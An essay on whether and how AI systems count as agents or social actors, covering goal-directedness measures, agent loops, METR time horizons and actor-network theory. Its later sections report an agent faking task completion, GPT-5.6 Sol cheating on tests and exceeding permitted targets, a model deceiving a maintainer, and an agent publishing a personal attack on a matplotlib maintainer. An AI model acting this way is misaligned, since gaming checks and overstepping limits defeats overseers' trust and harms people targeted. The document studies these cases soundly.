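Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, it is not an agent under the causal definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The thermostat and the process that created it do adapt when taken together, and Kenton and colleagues count that larger system as an agent.

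The verdict is the same for most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the fixed policy it produces generally is not. If the effects of the program's actions change during training, the policy will change too. Once the engineers stop training and fix the program's settings, the policy will stay the same even if its actions start to have the opposite effects.

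The causal and Bayesian tests differ in how they treat AlphaGo's network. Orseau and colleagues think the network is very naturally described in terms of goals. But if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would presumably go on collecting territory and lose, because its play is directed at winning only as a result of its training.

The result partly supports the view that a machine's makers are the real agents. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But the makers need not have foreseen what that process would produce, since training can adapt a policy in ways that no engineer planned.

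### A model that can read about the change

Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to tell a person in words that an action now has different consequences. One can tell a language model in the same way, so it might pass the test even though its settings, too, usually stay fixed after training.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, applied the test to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The researchers also instructed the model to get a user to say "banana". It steered the conversation towards the word, stopped once the user had said it, and kept trying if the user said "apple" instead.

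If this counts as adapting a policy, a language model can pass the causal test without help from its training process, at least for changes that someone can put into words. This is an inference from the two papers together. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is close to being the required kind of adaptive system, but say it is unclear how well terms such as "agent" and "policy" fit language models.

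One reason for doubt is that a new sentence in a prompt may change more than the situation it describes. In another trial, GPT-4 translated dangerous instructions from French, but refused when the user added that he already knew what they explained. The added sentence named the dangerous material, which may have led the model to recognise it for the first time or to give more weight to avoiding harm. This is more plausible than the simple reading, that GPT-4 first translated the instructions to inform the user and then refused because he no longer needed to be told.

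It is also unclear what counts as a change of policy. Ward and colleagues discuss programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers had trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and ran on to the end. A program trained on levels with coins in many places went for the coin wherever it was. Both programs had fixed settings, so the second could be described as adapting to the coin's new position or as following one unchanging rule whose input includes that position. Both descriptions also fit a language model that reads about an ambulance, as they did Michie's matchboxes.

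A stricter test of an AI agent would change its environment but keep the prompt the same. For example, researchers could swap the effects of two commands that a coding agent uses and see whether the agent works out from the results which command it now needs. If it did, it would be adapting to the effects of its actions, and the wording of the prompt could not explain its change in behavior.

### Whether language models use the abilities they have

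A system may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it does not apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to measure the latter. They define goal-directedness as:

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

A goal-directedness score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. For example, if towers built at random average 15 centimetres and a model that measures as well as this one could average 17, then a model whose towers average 16 scores one half. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

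The researchers used a simulated world containing three, four or five blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and a model can measure it as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of about 10 per cent. There were four main tasks:

- Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, which requires careful measuring.
- Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
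- Build those two towers, although one action in five goes wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt the work.
- Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

They also tested each part of a task separately, for instance by asking a model only to find the height of one block. They used these results to simulate how well the model would do on the whole task if it applied the same skill throughout. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

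Most of the models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below its ability.

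The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the measure captures a lasting trait. Longer conversations did not fully explain the shortfall. Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when they were left to do the whole task.

The measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers also train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity instead. The researchers left out models trained to reason at length because these often invented the results of their actions. All eight models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, though researchers can apply the method to any model.

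### Reading a model's map of a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined the inside of its network. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The model received the whole grid, including the walls, as text.

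The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as moving right. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. They suspect it had learned from its training text that keys matter in games.

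A wrong move could mean that the model was not pursuing the goal, or that it was pursuing it with a mistaken idea of the grid. To find out which, the researchers trained a second, small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the numbers inside the model before it began to reason. The probe identified about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly. It often placed the model and the goal a square or two from their true positions, and it was worse at finding walls.

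On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were the best available on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on this map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

These figures need some caution. On an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so some wrong moves would match a faulty map by luck. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one did. The researchers attribute this to picking a single most likely position for the model and for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the reconstructed maps did better than the real grid, but allowing more candidates also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

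They also found traces of plans. Another probe correctly predicted the model's next move 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent of the time afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The map of the grid was harder to recover after reasoning, perhaps because the network was now representing the next step more than the layout.

For Davidson, beliefs and desires must cause an action in the right way, and the experiment did not show that. When the researchers altered the numbers in a single layer at the places where they had read the map, the model's behaviour did not change. It changed only when they altered all the layers at once, and at other places in the text. The map might guide the model's moves or be a by-product of whatever does.

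### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first making choices that the system itself does not settle. They start from Barandiaran's conditions, which they divide into four, and argue that each of them requires such a choice:

- Where does the system end? A person holding a stick may or may not include the stick.
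- Does it cause its own actions? Kenton and colleagues concede that their answer depends on which variables the observer includes. If the observer leaves out the cheese, their method will conclude that the mouse's goal is to be in a certain square.
- Does it have a goal? A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Any behaviour at all is perfect for a system that values every outcome equally.
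- Does it adapt? Someone can call a fixed rule adaptive because its outputs vary with its inputs, or unadaptive because the rule stays the same.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and do not offer a formal proof. They also leave open how to choose a frame, their term for a set of these choices. One option they take from Dennett is to prefer whichever frame predicts and explains the most.

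Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that the mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its movements on the grid fit all three. If there is no cheese on the grid, every path is equally good for finding it, so a mouse that searches looks the same as one that wanders. If there are two mice and one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out.

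They do not think that looking inside a system solves the problem, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different means, and a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, with nothing in its head that stands for cheese. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a network's settings which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance.

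That experiment is weaker evidence than the argument it accompanies. The probe had to find something common to the raw settings of many separate networks, whereas Arghal and colleagues examined the activity of a single network as it worked. A goal could be easy to find in a network's activity even if it is hard to find by comparing settings across networks.

### What survives the objections

Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking down the aisle of a train moves slowly relative to the carriage and fast relative to the track. Once someone has chosen either frame, the passenger's speed is objective. Similarly, if two observers agree to consider the mouse's direction, the ice and the cheese, they can change the odds and see whether the mouse turns round. They will get the same result regardless of their prior opinions about the mouse.

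*The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly replies that a formal measure makes the observer's interpretation explicit by tying it to particular candidate goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025), for example, counts a system as an agent for a set of goals if its chance of achieving each goal is close enough to the best possible chance. Whoever uses this definition has to specify the goals, how complicated they may be and how much failure to tolerate, and the system then either meets the standard or does not.

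Rajcic and Søgaard can accept most of this. They think such measurements show how well a model of goals fits a system, and they allow that this may be useful in practice. Their objection holds against anyone who treats a score as the discovery of a goal inside the machine, or who applies a result from a grid with one mouse to a market full of competing programs. Systems can still be compared. For example, when two coding agents face the same obstacles with the same stated goal, one may persist where the other gives up.

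A statement that an AI system is an agent is incomplete unless it specifies the goal and the boundary of the system. The boundary matters most in disputes about responsibility. A frozen policy may be only a device when considered alone, but it becomes part of an agent that includes people if the boundary also takes in the company that trains the policy, watches the results and retrains it. A language model that adapts to what it reads may count as an agent even within the narrower boundary, but the company is still part of the wider one.

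## What lets an AI model act in the world

What a language model writes affects the world only if a person or a program does something with it. An AI agent includes such a program. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. Most of the philosophers' definitions require more, but anyone can check whether a system meets this one.

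### The loop

Suppose the owner of a café asks an agent to correct the opening hours on her website. The agent repeats the same few steps until it has finished:

1. The software sends the model a text that contains the owner's request, any standing instructions and a list of available actions, such as reading or changing a file.
2. The model writes a reply that proposes an action, for example reading the file behind the front page.
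3. The software recognises the proposal by its format and carries it out. It may ask the owner for approval first.
4. The software adds the result, here the contents of the file, to the end of the text and sends everything back to the model.

Next, the model may propose changing "6 pm" to "8 pm" and then loading the page to check the change. If the page still shows the old hours, that result also becomes part of the text, and the model may look for a second copy of the file. The loop ends when the model replies without proposing an action, the owner interrupts it, or it reaches a limit on time or cost.

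Let *c*ₜ be the text at step *t*, *a*ₜ the action the model proposes after reading it, and *o*ₜ the result. The next text is *c*ₜ₊₁ = *c*ₜ + *a*ₜ + *o*ₜ, where the plus sign means "followed by". The model's settings stay the same and only the text grows, but this is enough for the agent to respond to a failure.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that a system of this kind can have more agency than the model inside it. They adapt Kenton and colleagues' causal definition of agency, and ask whether a system acts towards an objective, represents the effects of its actions, and adjusts when those effects change. They rate a language model low on the second condition because they think it has learned only which responses tend to go with which prompts. But a model in a loop can try something and look at the result. The café's agent doesn't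 have to know in advance that the website has two copies of the file, because it can change one and see that the page stays the same.

### Memory, passwords, money, a timer and helpers

Developers can extend this loop without changing the model. Each addition increases the system's agency on at least one of the dimensions described by Dung and by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.

Memory mainly improves an agent's ability to plan. The software lets the model save notes to a file and adds them to the model's input the next time the agent runs. The café's agent might record that the owner shortens her hours every October, and prepare the change in September. Memory also makes the agent more autonomous in Dung's more demanding sense, since the agent now relies partly on what it has learned.

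Accounts and passwords raise an agent's efficacy. With the password to the website, the agent can publish a correction itself instead of drafting one for the owner to publish. Anthropic examined why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work of its own accord, and found that 12 per cent of the stops were requests for missing passwords or other access. A password usually permits more than the task requires. For example, an agent that can e-mail the café's weekly order can also e-mail anyone else from the same address.

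An AI agent can do more if it has money, because it can pay people to do things for it. An agent with a payment card could order a new sign for a café door, and a print shop and a courier would do the physical work. Anthropic found its models being used as agents to trade cryptocurrency for profit, although it could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

Running an agent on a schedule makes it more autonomous, because it no longer has to wait for a prompt. A timer can start the agent's loop every morning, so the agent checks a website before its owner wakes up. Someone still had to set the timer, so whether the agent starts its own behaviour depends on whether the timer counts as part of the agent.

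A system can pursue more complex goals with the help of other agents. The café's agent could split "open a second branch" into parts, then instruct one agent to compare rents and another to work out staffing. Each of these agents runs its own loop, and the owner may see only the final summary. Groups of agents can also behave in ways that none of them would alone.

The café owner still sets the final goal after all five additions. The additions also have little effect on intentionality, since a password does not make an agent better able to reflect on its reasons.

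### How long a task an agent can finish

An agent's permissions do not make it competent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures competence by the length of the tasks an agent can complete, where length means how long a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

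*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time), and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. If β were 1, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of 10 hours.

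The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. An agent with a two-hour horizon may also succeed reliably at some two-hour tasks and fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

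By 2026 the tests had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. The test set METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. It later warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published new measurements for METR that include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

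The trend is more certain than the figure of a week, because METR estimated most of the human times for the new tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

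### Work without an answer key

METR's older tasks are self-contained, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. Much paid work has neither feature, and agents do much worse at it. In the November update, METR asked models to design tests of AI that its own staff could use. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models also fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. Models did make some progress on the design task, where METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

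Agents also struggle with tasks drawn from real jobs. They completed only about one in four in a University of California, Berkeley benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (July 2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar gap in the company's own laboratory. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running models. With a horizon of 40 hours and β at 1, the formula above would predict success on 93 per cent of three-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because the value of β is only illustrative and the models may differ, but these details would not easily explain so large a gap.

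Naam (2026) concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have greatly overestimated AI. He calculates that, at 80 per cent reliability, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google sees. He inferred the longer horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so his argument counts more against extrapolating from the chart than against METR's measurements. Critics also replied that some of the tasks staff give an agent may be impossible.

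METR notes that the people it times come to each task with no background, like new employees, which explains part of the difference. An experienced employee knows why the last attempt failed and which colleague to ask, but the text an agent works from usually contains none of this. Agents can therefore be very good at choosing actions when the goal is clear and the results show whether they are getting closer, but poor at jobs where someone must first work out what a good result would be.

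### How much people leave to agents

Anthropic studied what people let agents do, mostly between October 2025 and early 2026, and measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits mattered as well as the models' abilities.

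New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest.

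Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Nearly half were in software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of all the actions, and only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. People had some part in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on the most complex, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one.

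Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. The company sells these agents, and its figures cannot settle this because Claude made the classifications and Anthropic could not see what its customers' staff checked afterwards. Use has since grown, and in a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic put the average at 20 hours of Claude Code per user per week. The 2025 AI Agent Index, in which academic researchers documented 30 leading agents, found that most developers tell outsiders little about safety and evaluations.

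### Steps nobody asked for

An agent that chooses its own steps may take some that its principal did not expect. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, defines instrumental goals as ones that nobody programmed but that help a system reach the goal it was given. He traces the idea to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that certain steps, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off, would help with almost any final goal, so very different systems might all take them.

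Most instrumental goals are harmless, and an agent could do nothing without them. The café owner never asked the agent to find the file behind her front page, but it had to find that file to correct the hours. If the agent lacked the password, searching her private messages for it would serve the same goal. She would probably object to that, but her request didn't rule it out.

Miehling and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent in a simulated workplace had to contact a particular colleague. When it could not find him, it gave another user his name. The task then looked complete, although the agent had not contacted the colleague.

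Cheating of this sort has become common enough to distort measurements. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success (eWeek, 2026).

OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards of the public product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Because Astra is the more capable model, this is good evidence that such behaviour is not an unavoidable result of skill, but it is weaker evidence about how Astra behaves in situations unlike the test. Some cases also involve more than cheating. According to Fourie, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in 2026 that a model had tried to deceive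 a software maintainer.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then looked into his past contributions and published a blog post that accused him by name of prejudice against AI and of guarding his own position.

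The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said that nobody had told the agent to write the post, and that they had not read it before it appeared. The operator had set the agent up to contribute to scientific software and mostly left it to handle replies itself. But its standing instructions were to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it believed it was right. The agent could edit the file containing these instructions, and the operator was not sure who had written each line.

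If this account is true, the agent itself decided to answer a refusal with a public attack, and it chose the target and the arguments. It is harder to say why. The agent may have been trying to pressure Shambaugh into accepting the code. It may instead have been following, crudely, the file's instruction not to back down. Or it may have continued the story as such stories often go, since the internet has many angry posts by programmers whose work was rejected.

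Repeating the episode under changed conditions could help separate these explanations. If the agent's goal was to get its code accepted, it should drop the attack when told that public criticism makes maintainers less willing to accept code. If it was following the file, it should stop once someone removes the line about not backing down. One blog post is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and even the basic facts are hard to check because the operator is anonymous.

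### Choosing means and choosing ends

Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means, which is finding one's own way to a given goal, from autonomy in ends, which is generating the goal. The agent that renamed a user had a lot of autonomy in means. It used a method that nobody had suggested, but somebody had given it the task, and renaming the user makes sense only as a way of appearing to complete that task.

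GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is less straightforward. The people who set the tasks wanted working solutions, but the model sometimes pursued a passing score instead. A likely cause is training that rewards passing automatic checks, which can teach a model to aim at the check. If so, the model had a goal that neither its makers nor its users intended. This mismatch, which Wiener described in 1960, gives some support to the claim that machines can have purposes people did not mean to give them. It does not show that the model formed the goal itself, because the training supplied it.

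An agent would show better evidence of autonomy in ends if it kept returning to a project that served neither its task nor its standing instructions, and that its training had not rewarded, even when this slowed its work on the task. The matplotlib agent does not meet that description, because its operator had told it to contribute code and to stand its ground. Even an agent that did meet it would not satisfy enactivists, because it would still have nothing to lose if the project failed.

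An agent can do harm that nobody ordered without having goals of its own. The accusation against Shambaugh was on the internet whether the agent resented him or was only following instructions in a file. The program's ability to publish text without anyone reading it first was what mattered to him.

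## When a system counts as an actor in society, and the case that it is still a tool

Something can be an actor, meaning that others must treat its outputs as decisions, without being an agent in the philosophers' sense. A fraud filter that blocks a diner's card is one example, and the program that accused Scott Shambaugh may be another. Sociologists have argued for decades about how widely to apply the word "actor", and some apply it to objects such as doors.

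### Door-closers and speed bumps

The French sociologist Bruno Latour helped create actor-network theory, which took shape around 1980. Researchers who use it trace everything that contributed to an event, without assuming in advance that only people act. Latour (2005), in *Reassembling the social*, treats anything that makes a difference to what others do as an actor, even if it has no intentions.

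Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, describes a door in Paris that visitors kept leaving open in winter. Staff could try to train every visitor or hire a porter, who might fall asleep. A hydraulic door-closer does the porter's job in any weather. To find out how much a thing does, Latour suggests imagining what people would have to do without it. By that measure hinges do a great deal, because without them anyone entering would have to knock a hole in the wall and then brick it up.

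Objects also place requirements on the people who use them, which Latour calls prescription. A door with a strong spring slams shut, so visitors have to get through quickly. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but it stores some of the energy of whoever pushes the door, so Latour's grandmother and small nephews could not get in without help.

His other example is the speed bump, which the French call a "laid policeman". An authority that wants drivers to slow down can post a man with a flag, put up a sign or build a bump. A driver can ignore the sign, but ignoring the bump may break the car's suspension. In Latour's terms, an authority that builds the bump has delegated a policeman's job to it.

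One objection is that this definition makes everything an actor, since hammers, baskets and shopping lists all make a difference to what people do. If AI systems are actors only in the way that baskets are, calling them actors does not explain what is new about them.

In *Actor-network theory*, Elder-Vass credits the theory with making social scientists pay attention to material things, but argues that it erases the difference between things and people. One of its founders, Michel Callon, wrote of researchers negotiating with scallops. Elder-Vass answers that scallops cannot negotiate and only failed to behave as the scientists expected, which an observer may see as refusal. People can interpret, judge and reflect on their circumstances, and he thinks a theory that ignores this cannot explain what people contribute. He allows that computerised robots come close to some of these abilities.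 Trevor Pinch, another sociologist who wrote about traffic-calming devices, also wanted to put intention and meaning back at the centre of the subject.

Latour did not think that things act the way people do. He listed many ways a thing can contribute to an outcome without causing it alone, such as allowing, encouraging or blocking it. But he conceded, in *A useful clarification about non-humans and ANT* (2014), that the topic had created "some light and a lot of obscurity". His definition is useful for noticing what a device contributes, but a narrower one is needed to show whether some AI systems now have a place in society like that of companies and governments.

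### The four-actor model

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, offer one. They say that an entity functions as an actor when three things are true of the people and organisations around it:

- They have to organise their behaviour around its operations.
- They treat its outputs as decisions or actions that call for a response.
- They cannot easily bypass or override its influence.

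They call this a "functional, not ontological" claim, meaning that it concerns the role a system plays and implies nothing about consciousness or personhood. Their precedent is the company. They say the law came to treat companies as actors because people were already bargaining with them, regulating them and holding them to account, and nobody first had to show that a company has a soul. List and Pettit make the more demanding argument that a company has attitudes of its own.

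In the paper's account, society is usually pictured as a triangle with people, the state and enterprises at its corners. Technologies are the arrows between the corners because each actor uses them to affect the others. In the four-actor model, some AI systems move from the arrows to a corner of their own. Each actor can then check the others. People can refuse to use an AI system, governments can ban it and firms can limit what it can do. The paper's title refers to the proverbial gorilla that sits wherever it wants while everyone else makes space.

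Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do not count markets as actors, although no trader can ignore a price. A price emerges from many separate trades, so there is no single entity that set it and could be questioned about it. They consider a market a mechanism for coordinating actors, and they exclude the media and culture for similar reasons. A fraud filter, by contrast, has a clear boundary and produces a separate output for each payment, which a customer can dispute and a regulator can examine.

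This reasoning counts against part of Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' own model. They say that AI acts on the other three by, among other things, polarising norms, displacing workers and moving faster than regulators can. These effects come from thousands of systems and the people who use them, not from any single system. They could answer that "enterprises" also covers many separate actors, and they do say that there are many AI actors. But people can usually identify which enterprise raised a price or closed a factory. The criterion therefore gives much stronger support for calling a particular fraud filter an actor than for calling AI in general one.

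### From a thermostat to an AI agent

Whether a system meets the criterion often depends on who is dealing with it.

| System | Do others organise their behaviour around it? | Do they treat its outputs as decisions? | Is it hard to bypass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Slightly | No | No |
| Navigation service | Yes | Drivers treat them as advice | Not for drivers, but it is for people who live on the route |
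| Fraud filter | Yes | Yes | For the customer, yes; for the bank, less so |
| AI agent that drafts e-mails for approval | Its user does | No, they are proposals | No |
| AI agent that publishes by itself | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes |
| Traffic light | Yes | Arguably | Fairly hard |
| River | Yes | No | Yes |

When a thermostat turns the heating on, nobody calls this a decision, because somebody chose 20 degrees and the device only maintains it. If an office manager has locked the dial, a cold employee complains to the manager.

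Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that millions of drivers who change their routes are responding to another actor's decisions. Each driver can ignore the directions, though, so the people who live along the new routes are a better example. Someone on a quiet street may find it full of cars every evening because a navigation app has calculated that the street saves drivers a minute. Deleting the app would not help her. She would have to ask the council to close the street to through traffic, and the council would then be adjusting to the app as well.

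The fraud filter meets all three conditions for the customer. The restaurant cannot take her payment, and she has to ring the bank and ask someone to reverse the filter's decision. The bank's managers can change the threshold or switch the filter off, so for them it is closer to a tool, though doing either may become harder over time. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe how organisations redesign their procedures around a system and train staff to work with it, until removing it would disrupt everything else. A bank that no longer employs anyone to check payments by hand would have to choose between accepting more fraud and blocking more customers.

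An AI agent may have far more agency than the filter and still be less of an actor. If the café owner approves every e-mail before her agent sends it, the people who receive the e-mails are responding to her decisions. If the agent orders 60 bread rolls by itself, the baker has to respond, but he will probably treat the order as the café's. Shambaugh's experience was different because he could refuse the agent's code but could not stop the blog post, and because at first nobody knew whose agent it was. At the other extreme, nobody has to adjust to a chess program that plays only against itself, though Dennett would call it an agent.

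The traffic light is a harder test of the criterion, because drivers organise their behaviour around it and treat red as an order. Latour points out that a driver can cross on red, but anyone who did so regularly would soon have an accident or lose their licence. By the wording of the criterion, the light seems to be an actor, and perhaps the speed bump is too.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that people who rely on AI are outsourcing "discretion, not just processing". They do not include discretion in their criterion, but adding it as a fourth condition would exclude the speed bump and the fixed-cycle traffic light. An engineer who sets a light to a fixed cycle knows what it will show at any given time, so she has already made the decision for every driver. The bank's filter learned from past payments how to score new ones, so nobody at the bank knows in advance which card it will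 block. A light that learned its own timing from the traffic might likewise be an actor. The drawback is that the criterion would no longer depend only on how others respond to a system, because somebody would also have to find out how it works.

A river does not meet the criterion because nobody treats a flood as a decision, even though towns build walls against the river and cannot make it go away. But if a village believed that a god in the river sent floods as punishment, the criterion, taken literally, would make the river an actor in that village. To avoid this, the criterion should also require that the output depend on the particulars of the case, as people who treat it as a decision assume it does. A flood does not depend on what the villagers deserve, so the river would still not count as an actor. The filter meets the requirement because its output depends on what the customer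 bought and where, and might have been different if she had spent less.

### What "not an agent" leaves open

Many writers still say that AI is a tool. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to Harari's claim on *The Daily Show*. Margaryan says that an agent acts with forethought and intention, monitors and corrects its own conduct, and reflects on itself, and that machines cannot currently do these things. She also objects to calling AI a collaborator, because collaboration requires partners of similar status who can both take moral responsibility. She would rather people decide what is worth doing and use AI to do it.

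Current coding agents can make plans and criticise them, which is at least part of what Margaryan requires. Whether this counts as real forethought and reflection depends mostly on how one defines those words.

Even if Margaryan were right about every ability, her argument would not settle whether AI systems can be actors. The fraud filter has none of these abilities, yet it still stops the diner from paying. Her argument is also partly a recommendation, since she says that AI "should remain firmly under human control". People can share that aim and still doubt that their bank works that way today.

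Margaryan's worry about dependence is close to what Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe in organisations that can no longer work without a system, but the two sides disagree about what to call such a system.

Latour would not accept that anything is only a tool. He writes that tools "always modify the goals you had in mind", and compares drawing with a pencil to drawing with charcoal. An employer might buy software to find good applicants and, after a year, think of a good applicant as one with a high score. This is a small example of Winner's reverse adaptation. It shows that using a tool can change the user more than the simple picture suggests, but it does not show that the tool is an agent, because the change can happen without the software deciding anything.

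### Purposes that come from outside

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that AI systems have no purposes except those people give them. He says an agent needs its own intention, an internal representation of its situation, a moment of conscious decision and responsibility for the result. A chatbot may answer the same question in different ways, but only because its developers built in randomness. When a system does not serve its purpose, its makers and operators modify it, as they would any other tool. He also prefers the term "automated driving" to "autonomous driving", because people set the goals and rules, and the car has freedom only in how it reaches those goals.

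Evidence has weakened one of the factual claims, Rehak's claim that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation. Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map of a maze from inside a language model, although they did not prove that the map guided the model's moves. The point about random choice is correct but does not settle much. Even with the randomness switched off, so that a model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, its developers may not have foreseen that answer.

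The claim about purposes is stronger. People chose what the fraud filter should look for and what the café's agent should do. But an employer also gives a bank clerk her purposes at work. When she turns down a mortgage by applying the bank's policy, the couple who wanted the house must treat her refusal as a decision. Unlike the filter, she has purposes of her own, which might lead her to bend the policy or resign. That difference is important when deciding whom to blame, but it may not affect the couple's immediate plans.

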